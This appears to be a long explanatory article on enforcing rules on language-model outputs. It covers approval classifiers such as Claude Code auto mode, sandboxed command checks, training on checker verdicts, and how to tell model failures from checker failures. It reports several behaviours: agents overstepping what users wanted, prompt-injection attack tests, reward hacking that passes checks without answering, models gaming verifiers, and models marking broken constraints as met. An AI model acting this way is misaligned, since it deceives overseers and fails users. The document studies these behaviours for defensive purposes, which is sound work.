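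Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing those in the project, run without a check. For everything else, the classifier, a language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

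On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%.

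If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five in six refusals would still be wrong. Anthropic reduces the effect of wrong refusals by returning the reason for each refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

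*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness with 128 requests that left the scope of the task unclear. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among those it was meant to check. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but they suggest that auto mode protects users much less when their instructions are vague.

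### Classifiers compared with people

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

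The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous cases that Ji and colleagues used. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that a rule is safe because a person approves every action.

Other tests examined deliberate attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic which attacks had succeeded, Anthropic improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on sets that included previously unseen attacks. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of the classifier's effect because only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it.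 Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's system for approving actions. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

### Observing a command's effects before approving it

A classifier that reads only the command lacks information it needs, like a checker for rule C without the booking record. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's files define under the name `clean`. It may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

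*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. An LLM judge reads a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command destroyed a file, and on 102 safe versions with the same request and command. The same model was the judge in the last three rows of the table.

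| What decided whether the command ran | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A judge that read the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same judge with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same judge with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the judge prevented harm mainly by blocking so much that it also stopped most of the safe tasks. With them, it could tell the two versions apart. The auto mode result doesn't measure Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues replaced both the agent and the classifier with other companies' models. The tasks were also designed to hide the harm from anyone who read only the command. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the differences were smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of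 tasks without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

Caper added about two seconds or less per command, not counting the judge's decision, which took about three. But it can undo only changes inside the isolated copy, so it has to block network access during the trial run. The airline could similarly try a cancellation on a copy of its database, as long as the trial didn't also send the customer a confirmation email.

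## Training the model on the checker's verdicts

Blocks, retries and gates don't change the model, so it keeps producing violations. A developer who can retrain the model can also use the checker's verdicts to make violations less likely. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. When an automatic check supplies the scores, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

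### From verdicts to rewards

A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each reply a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model to make replies with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

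Suppose two of eight replies keep to rule A's limit of 120 words. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two short replies score +1.73 and the six long ones score −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

With several rules, the developer has to combine the verdicts. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if the reply passes the check for rule *i* and 0 if it fails. Two common rewards are

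all-pass reward = *v₁* × *v₂* × … × *vₙ*

pass-rate reward = (*v₁* + *v₂* + … + *vₙ*) / *n*.

The all-pass reward matches the actual goal, but it gives a reply that breaks one rule the same score as one that breaks them all. Although the pass-rate reward gives credit for partial success, it can leave one rule neglected. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained a small program generator on 60 checks. At one point in training with the pass-rate reward, its programs passed 98% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. Their method, POLPO, ranks one output above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. At the same point in training, POLPO had raised the chance of passing that check to 99%.

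Both rewards measure whether the model's replies pass the checks, not whether they follow the rules. For one rule, the average reward equals the chance that an attempt passes in a retry loop, (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*) + *v*(1 − *c*). Training can increase it by lowering the violation rate *v*, which is what the developer wants, or by lowering the catch rate *c*, in which case the model learns to write violations the checker doesn't recognise. If the judge for rule B (no promise of compensation) misses "I'm sure the airline will want to put this right", training rewards a reply containing that sentence as much as one with no promise. The formula also leaves out whether the reply answers the customer's question.

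### Gains on familiar and new rules

Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, also trained models on the types of rule in IFEval and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. The table gives results for a version of Tülu 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to test general answer quality.

| Training | IFEval (familiar types) | IFBench (new types) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
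| Reward from checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from checks and a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks alone raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so the model learned more than the rules it had practised. But it still failed more than half of that test. Its general answers also became much worse, although its scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

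The variety of the training rules affected how well models did. Models trained on sentence limits from 20 to 40 and tested on limits from 1 to 20, for example, did worse than models trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least about as well as training on the test range. An airline that may later change its 120-word limit should therefore train on many different limits.

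Rules that code can't check need a judge to score them during training. *VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with an LLM judge, and its model scored 84.5% on IFEval. The score was 74.7% without the judge and 76.2% without the code checks. The training covered five types of constraint, but the model also improved on most of the other types in IFEval.

The gains are smaller when a response must follow many rules at once. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on data from Pyatkin and colleagues and measured how often its responses followed every rule in the prompt.

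| Constraints in the prompt | Before training | All-pass reward | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.1% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 45.8% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 28.6% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 19.8% | 26.2% |

Even with POLPO, about three quarters of responses to prompts with five constraints broke at least one. Larger models can follow instructions much better even before reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a model after pre-training, reports an IFEval score of 88.3% before reinforcement learning and 95.4% after it. The reinforcement learning also covered reasoning and coding, so the gain can't all be attributed to the stage devoted to instructions.

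### Replies that pass without answering

The fall in AlpacaEval scores is in some cases due to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it is supposed to encourage. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a maths problem about a flower shop, where the response had to include certain keywords and highlight several sections. The trained model wrote the keywords over and over in bold and never solved the problem.

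In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used IFBench's programs to check the constraints, and had LLM judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request with the constraint removed.

They first tested existing models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on an explanation it wrote without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. All the models they tested both ways answered well without constraints, but those that satisfied constraints most often tended to give the worst answers when constrained. Artificial Analysis's IFBench leaderboard measures only whether responses satisfy the constraints, so a high rank there doesn't show that a model answers well.

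The researchers then trained three models, two of them both with and without reasoning, making five set-ups. The table gives averages over all five. CALIF is the correction they propose.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward from checks only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

In one example, the user asked what a piece of code does and required that no word appear more than five times. The original model explained the code clearly and followed the rule. After training on the checks, the model answered only "config". In another example, the user asked for definitions of four musical terms in a list with unusual markers, and the trained model listed the terms with the right markers but didn't define them.

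Yoon and colleagues report average quality, not the share of responses that were hacks, but the damage doesn't seem to come from a few isolated cases. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained one passed. It fell by 1.26 points even where both had passed, so training worsened answers that had needed no correction.

Not all of this loss is hacking, because some constraints unavoidably make an answer less useful. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary under this rule will be worse than the best one without it. But that can't explain "config", since the original model had shown that a good answer was possible.

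### Rewarding the answer as well as the rule

The simplest remedy is to add a second reward for quality. Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference model, which is trained to predict how much people will like a response. If a response earned a positive reward from the checks, they added 1 to that reward when the preference model's score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but removed most of the gain on new types of rule (see the first table).

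*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a response only if it passes both the ordinary checks and a further one called IntentCheck. IntentCheck uses an LLM judge to identify the instruction's purpose and decide whether the response achieves it.

To measure hacking, the researchers wrote "trip wires", each of which pairs an instruction that invites a known shortcut with a program that detects it. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and checks whether the model just returns `<<title>>`. Training never used the results, so the model wasn't rewarded for avoiding detection. With rewards from scripts alone, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. Adding IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The trip wires cover four known kinds of shortcut and use instructions chosen to elicit them, so these figures don't give the hack rate in ordinary use.

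The largest model trained this way, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval, while its average over 12 tests of general ability hardly changed. A version trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval but had a high hack rate, so anyone who compared only IFEval scores would have chosen the worse training method.

CALIF doesn't need a second judge. It relies on the original model's own estimate of how likely a response is as an answer to the request without the constraint. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraint and one without. Let ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ be the average log-probability per token of these two responses, both calculated for the request alone. During training, CALIF computes the same figure, ℓ, for every new response. If ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward is

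- the pass-rate reward, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- the pass-rate reward plus a bonus of 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the response passes at least one check;
- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

"Config" is an improbable answer to a request for an explanation, so its likelihood would probably fall below ℓ₀ and it would earn no bonus. The upper limit is there because models can hack likelihood too. When the researchers simply rewarded higher likelihood, one model's responses became repetitive and grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677. Their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

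Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight responses pass and four of them earn the bonus, those four score +1 and the rest −1, whatever the size of the bonus. This probably explains why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality in the researchers' tests.

CALIF keeps less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction that training on the checks alone achieves. But its models beat the originals on 40 of 45 measures from three broader tests of instruction following, compared with 14 of 45 for models trained on the checks alone. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour worked less well. With a penalty strong enough to preserve its quality, one model satisfied 23.0% of constraints, up from 22.2%.

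Yoon and colleagues also tried adding a bonus from an LLM judge, which generally produced higher scores for quality than CALIF. However, the training and evaluation judges used the same scoring prompt, so those scores may partly reflect training toward that prompt's criteria.

### When the checker accepts violations

IFBench's programs usually check the constraint correctly, and the hacked responses do satisfy it. A judge for rule B would also accept some promises, and training could make those promises more common.

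Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested an extreme case. A small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately shown the model such wrong answers beforehand, so the result doesn't show how bad the problem usually is.

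They also proved that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the answers the checker accepted were right. The model learns only from the checker's verdicts, so the record would look the same either way. Suppose two airlines train the same model with the same judge, but only one of them considers "a goodwill gesture" a promise. Their training records will be statistically identical, even if one of the models repeatedly breaks its airline's rule.

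The remedy is to get correct labels from another source. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and added a correction that pushed the model away from the wrong ones. The final model's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their task had known answers, but for rule B people would have to supply the labels. One pass through Yoon and colleagues' training data would produce about 763,000 responses (95,373 prompts with eight responses each).

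Researchers disagree about how much training amplifies a checker's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training still works despite mistaken approvals and any hacking comes from the original model, and another in which training makes hacking worse. Both could be right about different kinds of error. A checker that approves violations at random gives the model nothing to exploit, because no particular wording passes more often. But if the checker always misses the same phrase, the model can learn to use it.

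*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of learned shortcuts in released models. Models had to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained on checkers' verdicts, sometimes listed the answer for each example instead, which satisfied the checker. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which weren't trained this way, never did this. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests that the training contributes to the shortcuts but doesn't isolate its effect.

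A developer can look for such loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many generated outputs to see which bad ones it accepts. The airline could test the judge for rule B on vague assurances and indirect offers before using it as a reward. Fuzzing can only find loopholes that the test outputs trigger.

### What training does to enforcement

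Training lowers the violation rate, but any reply can still break the rule, so the airline would still need its gate for rule C and a check on replies for rule B. The old check may not work as well after training.

The airline's assistant sends 20,000 replies a day, 400 of which contain a promise, and a judge catches 90% of those 400. In the invented figures below, the airline trains the model on the judge's verdicts, and the promises the judge can detect almost disappear while the ones it misses become somewhat more common.

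| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the judge catches | 360 | 18 |
| Promises the judge misses | 40 | 60 |
| Violation rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 23% |
| Promises delivered if the airline blocks flagged replies | 40 | 60 |

The violation rate has fallen by four fifths, and the judge detects 95% fewer promises. Yet customers receive more promises than before, because the remaining violations are mostly ones the judge can't detect. If the judge's mistakes were random, the promises it detects and the promises it misses would both fall, and the airline would be better off.

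To find out which of these has happened, the airline needs people to label a new random sample of replies after training. The old sample isn't suitable because it contains the old model's violations. A second judge that wasn't used in training can also help, as long as it doesn't miss the same phrases as the first.

Public benchmarks also need to be kept separate from the training data. Rufus-Air's initial training data excluded 151 examples because their text overlapped with IFEval or IFBench. This guards against memorised prompts, but the model can still train on the same types of rule that the benchmarks test.

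## Telling a model failure from a checker failure

If the checker wrongly flags a reply, retraining the model won't fix the problem. Before the airline changes anything, it has to know whether the reply breaks the rule and, if so, whether the model could have followed it. The same questions arise when the checker passes a reply and a customer later complains about it. The four main explanations are that the model can't follow the rule, that it can but didn't, that the checker made a mistake, or that the rule has two reasonable readings.

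### Six tests

Each of these tests rules out some of the explanations. They work better on a few dozen outputs than on one.

1. **Label the output by hand.** Two people read the rule and the output separately, without seeing the checker's verdict. If both say that a flagged output complies, the checker is wrong. If they still disagree after discussing it, the rule probably has two readings. If both say that the output breaks the rule, the model failed, and the other tests help to find out why.
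2. **Ask the model to restate the rule.** This should happen in a copy of the conversation, so that the question can't influence the original. If the model omits or misstates the rule, the application may have dropped it from the context, or its wording may be unclear. A correct restatement makes these causes unlikely but doesn't show that the model will follow the rule.
3. **Give the model the rule alone.** The request stays the same, but the other rules and the earlier conversation are gone. If the model now complies, something in the full prompt was getting in the way.
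4. **Ask the model to check its own output.** If it finds the violation, a retry with feedback may be enough. If it approves the output, the airline shouldn't use it as its own checker for this rule.
5. **Sample again many times.** A single compliant output shows that the model can comply. Even 100 failures in a row leave room for a success rate of about 3%.
6. **Change the checker.** A second checker of a different kind, such as a program in place of a judge, reviews the same outputs. People then label the ones on which the two checkers disagree.

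For a flagged output, two of the tests usually settle where to look.

| What people say about the output | Rule alone, many attempts | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It complies | Not needed | The checker made a mistake | The checker |
| They disagree | Not needed | The rule has two readings | The wording of the rule |
| It breaks the rule | Some attempts comply | The model can comply but didn't | The rest of the prompt, or the enforcement |
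| It breaks the rule | No attempt complies | The model probably can't comply | The model, or the rule |

Even rule A (at most 120 words) can be read in two ways. Suppose the word counter rejects a reply at 122 words because it counts "check-in" and "stand-by" as two words each. Someone who counts each as one word gets 120. The airline has to define "word" before either count can be called wrong.

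### Flags on compliant outputs

People who read flagged outputs sometimes find nothing wrong with them. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had GPT-5-Pro check 200 model outputs against written instructions for their form. It failed 37. The researchers then read ten outputs that had failed and ten that had passed, and judged that all 20 clearly complied.

The prompt probably explains part of this, because it instructed GPT-5-Pro to fail any output it was uncertain about. Accepting the verdicts without checking them would have given a violation rate of 18.5%, when the true rate may have been close to zero.

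Ten flags are too few to show that all 37 were wrong. The 95% interval allows about 28% of them, or ten, to be real violations. The researchers also had a reason to find the outputs compliant, since their main results depended on it. They attribute the flags to vague requirements such as conciseness, yet they put none of the 20 outputs in their category for unclear cases, where outside reviewers might have put some.

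A flag can also be correct but misleading about the cause. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with up to 12 rules each and checked every rule with code. One rule banned a letter of the alphabet. The models failed it 5,267 times, and those failures fell into four groups.

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
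| The model attempted the task and used the letter | 4,022 (76%) |
| The model declined the task, and its explanation contained the letter | 989 (19%) |
| The model restated the rule and used the letter in doing so | 210 (4%) |
| The program mishandled capital letters | 46 (1%) |

Refusals accounted for 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, and training the model to avoid letters would not prevent those refusals. The first version of the program that sorted the failures found only eight cases in which a model had restated the rule. Vasileva corrected the program after reading some of the failures.

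### Faults between the model and the checker

Sometimes the model and the checker both work, but the software between them passes on the wrong text. Vasileva asked the models to put their answers between two tags and scored only the text inside. If the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. As a result, much of its score comes from applying the rules to text that wasn't meant as an answer. Leaving out the tags breaks an instruction, but not one of the rules that the test was meant to measure.

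A low token limit can also make a model look unable to follow the rules. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second place among the 15 models when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

The airline can find such faults by storing the exact text that the checker receives. Whoever labels an output should first check that this text is complete.

### Models that restate a rule and break it

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) applied several of these tests to the same outputs. The study introduced DriftBench, a set of 38 research briefs from fields such as ecology and economics. Each brief gives a research question, five to eight hard constraints (such as a budget or a minimum sample size), and a few forbidden changes.

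In the main condition, the model proposes a study, receives four requests to improve it, and writes its final proposal in the sixth turn. One of the requests is "Add one more component that would make the evidence harder to criticise." The model has standing instructions to refuse any improvement that would violate a hard constraint.

Three other conditions serve as comparisons. In the first, the model writes its proposal in a single turn. In the second, it receives only the word "Continue." between the first and last turns. In the third, it faces the same pressure but reviews the brief after the second and fourth turns. Seven models worked through every brief twice in each condition. Twelve of the 2,128 planned runs failed, leaving 2,116.

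After each of the first five turns, the researcher asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to repeat the constraints and forbidden changes. The models did this almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 81.2% when a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off most of its answers, and 100% with a higher limit.

Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then scored the final proposals from 0 to 4 on how well they kept the constraints. The table shows how often a model under pressure restated the brief correctly but wrote a proposal that scored below 4.

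| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The average score fell between the single-turn and pressure conditions with both judges, from 3.77 to 3.45 with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower, so changing the judge changed the score more than pressure did. The judges also differed on which model did worst. Most proposals under pressure scored 3 or 4, and half a point often decided whether a run counted. The fall in scores is therefore much better established than any percentage in the table.

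The percentages also include proposals that scored 3, which means they break no constraint but stretch one or handle it ambiguously. Of the runs counted with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 91.1% scored 3. But the line between stretching and breaking a constraint depends heavily on the judge's prompt. When Kruthof prompted GPT-5.4 to judge sceptically, it gave a score below 3 to 87.0% of the counted runs it reviewed.

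Pressure didn't cause every failure. When each model's judge came from a different company, 33.2% of single-turn proposals received less than full marks, compared with 31.3% in the "Continue." condition and 53.2% under pressure. The requests for improvement raised the share, but extra turns alone made no clear difference. Pressure also can't explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's failures in a small trial with programming tasks, where it fell short in 19 of 20 single-turn runs and 16 of 20 under pressure.

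### Evidence that a model could have complied

Turn-by-turn scores give a better idea of what a model can do. In 38 of the pressure runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 42.1% of proposals fell short after the first turn and 78.9% after the second, which followed just one request for improvement. So in at least a third of these runs, the model first wrote a proposal that the judge considered compliant, then replaced it with one that the judge considered noncompliant.

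The model may not have been able to produce a better study that also kept every constraint, but it could always have complied by declining the request, as its instructions told it to. GPT-5.4 received the same briefs and requests, and its scores hardly changed.

The experiment doesn't show why the other models violated their constraints. A restatement shows that a model can reproduce a constraint on request, but not how much the constraint influenced the proposal. Kruthof studied only what the models wrote, so the results also don't show whether a model's internal states reflect the violation.

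Reminders didn't solve the problem, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the cause. Reviewing the brief twice during the conversation lowered Qwen3-235B's rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 93.4% to 92.1%. In another experiment, on the four models with the highest rates, a second model checked the proposal after each of the first five turns and warned the first model about clear violations. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved measurably, from 76.3% to 50.0%. An airline that adds reminders or warnings to its assistant's context should therefore measure whether they work for its own model.

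One run contains both a model failure and a checker failure. The brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and kept that number to the end, although its last restatement correctly gave 10,000. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the proposal as a whole, labeled the limit ambiguous and gave the proposal a 3. When the same judge model checked the constraints one by one, it flagged the limit as ten times too low. The requests for improvement didn't cause Gemini's mistake, because it was already in the first proposal.

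### Asking the model to check its own work

The model in that run also ended its proposal with a checklist that put the limit at 1,000 and marked it as met. DriftBench's instructions asked for such a checklist in every answer, which let Kruthof test how well the models checked their own work.

For five of the models, LLM judges identified 282 cases under pressure in which a final proposal had stretched or broken a constraint. A program found 229 of these constraints in the models' closing checklists. The models had marked 223 as met, given no verdict on six and flagged none. They also flagged none of 4,052 constraints that the proposals had kept, so the checklists were no more informative than a judge that approves everything.

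Some of the 282 cases may be the judges' mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.6 reread 50 of them, it classified 6 as real departures and 19 as compliant, and left the other 25 undecided. Often the text didn't contain enough information, as when a proposal claimed to meet a budget without listing its costs. If many of the cases were false alarms, the models were right not to flag them. The judges classified only 14 of the 282 as plain violations. Seven of those appeared in a checklist, and the models didn't flag any of them either.

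Asking a model to check its output in a separate request might work better than asking for a checklist at the end of the same answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models write text to an instruction, then asked each one, in a new call, whether its text followed it. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when the task was to give a valid example of a concept, but −0.08 when it was to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning.

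If a model disagrees with itself, it made a mistake in either writing or judging, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is only mildly reassuring. In a comparison on medical questions, the models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to repeat more physician-confirmed errors. The airline can use a self-check to find violations, because a person can verify each one, but it shouldn't treat a model's approval of its own reply as evidence that the reply complies.

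### Violations that people found and the judge missed

Checkers also miss violations. Kruthof and three volunteers labelled final proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Each constraint's final label was the median of three. The table compares the results for 109 proposals with the LLM judge's verdicts, counting a score of 2 or less as a flag.

| | Judge flags the proposal | Judge passes the proposal |
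|---|---|---|
| People found a violation | 5 | 25 |
| People found no violation | 2 | 77 |

The judge caught 5 of 30 violating proposals, or 17% (95% interval 7% to 34%). Although its false-alarm rate is only 2.5%, using it as a filter would hardly change what users receive. Blocking the seven proposals it flagged would reduce the share containing a violation from 27.5% (30 of 109) to 24.5% (25 of 102).

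The judge may have been at a disadvantage because it read each model's closing checklist, which claimed compliance, while the human labellers saw the proposal without the checklist. Nobody has tested how much this mattered, though it would be easy to do. If the airline's assistant ends its replies with a sentence such as "This reply follows our compensation policy", the airline can remove that sentence before the judge reads the reply.

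The human labels aren't certain either. For one set of 55 proposals, three people reported 31, 46 and 86 violations. The kappa between pairs of labellers ranged from 0.38 to 0.87, whereas the kappas for MCJudgeBench were all above 0.8. Kruthof had written the constraints so that a non-expert could check them, but some evidently had more than one reading, so the count of 30 might have been quite different with other labellers.

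The human labels support the main finding that pressure leads to more violations. People found a violation in 2 of 26 single-turn proposals and in 15 of 41 proposals made under pressure, so the effect is not just an artifact of LLM judges.

High agreement between two checkers can be more reassuring than it should be. Programs could test 104 of DriftBench's 234 constraints, and where a proposal contained a relevant number, they agreed with the LLM judge in 96.3% of cases. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16, because both checkers passed nearly every case. The programs flagged 0.5% and the judge 3.9%.

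### Many rules at once

A model that can follow each rule on its own may still fail to follow them all at once. Vasileva measured this with 36 kinds of rule, most of them more unusual than the rules an airline would write. For example, one required the sequence of sentence lengths to be the same forwards and backwards.

With eight rules in the prompt, the 15 models followed each rule 40.7% of the time on average but followed all eight in only 5.7% of responses. The share of responses that followed every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the best model, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at three or fewer for the other twelve.

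The results for single rules help separate inability from failure to comply. When a required number of paragraphs was the only rule, the models met it almost every time, but across all prompts that included it, they met it 40% of the time. They clearly can count paragraphs, so the other rules must have interfered or used up effort that the task needed. When the only rule was to include a sentence correctly stating the text's own word count, the models succeeded 22% of the time, so the difficulty there lies mostly in the rule itself. But 22% is an average across the 15 models, and some of them may manage it easily.

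Vasileva argues that the rules don't interfere with each other. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, except where two rules depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. On this account, each added rule makes every rule slightly harder to keep, and the chance of keeping them all is roughly the product of the separate chances, though the approximation is loose. Given six rules, GPT-5.5 kept each one 85.8% of the time, which would give a 40% chance of keeping all six (0.858⁶). It kept all six in at least half of its responses, so its failures must have been somewhat concentrated in the same responses.

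### When more attempts don't help

Sampling a model repeatedly should show whether it can ever comply. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt followed every rule. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts should raise its success rate to 83%, a gain of 53 points. The three models' largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts.

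The attempts almost always differed in wording but tended to fail on the same prompts, so the simple retry formula would have been far too optimistic. This suggests that each model could handle some prompts reliably and others hardly at all. But five failed attempts don't prove that a model can't handle a prompt, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all five about 77% of the time.

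Other kinds of help had mixed results. Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having them check and revise their own responses raised the share of fully compliant responses by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures came from its token limit. Its share of fully compliant responses fell below half at three rules with the original limit, and at five with a larger one.

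If no attempt complies, the prompt may also be impossible. Vasileva deliberately included some prompts with contradictory rules, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". These prompts are a useful test of the checking programs, and no response to them passed every check. The airline could run the same test with the 150-word legal notice that can't fit within rule A's limit. If any reply passes every check, at least one of the checks is faulty.

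This test doesn't find every fault, though. One rule asked for an exact number of code blocks. Vasileva audited the responses that passed its check and found that 82.4% contained empty blocks. According to its published description, the check requires that blocks not be empty, so either the description or the program is wrong. The instruction itself doesn't clearly forbid empty blocks, so a model that writes them has followed it literally.
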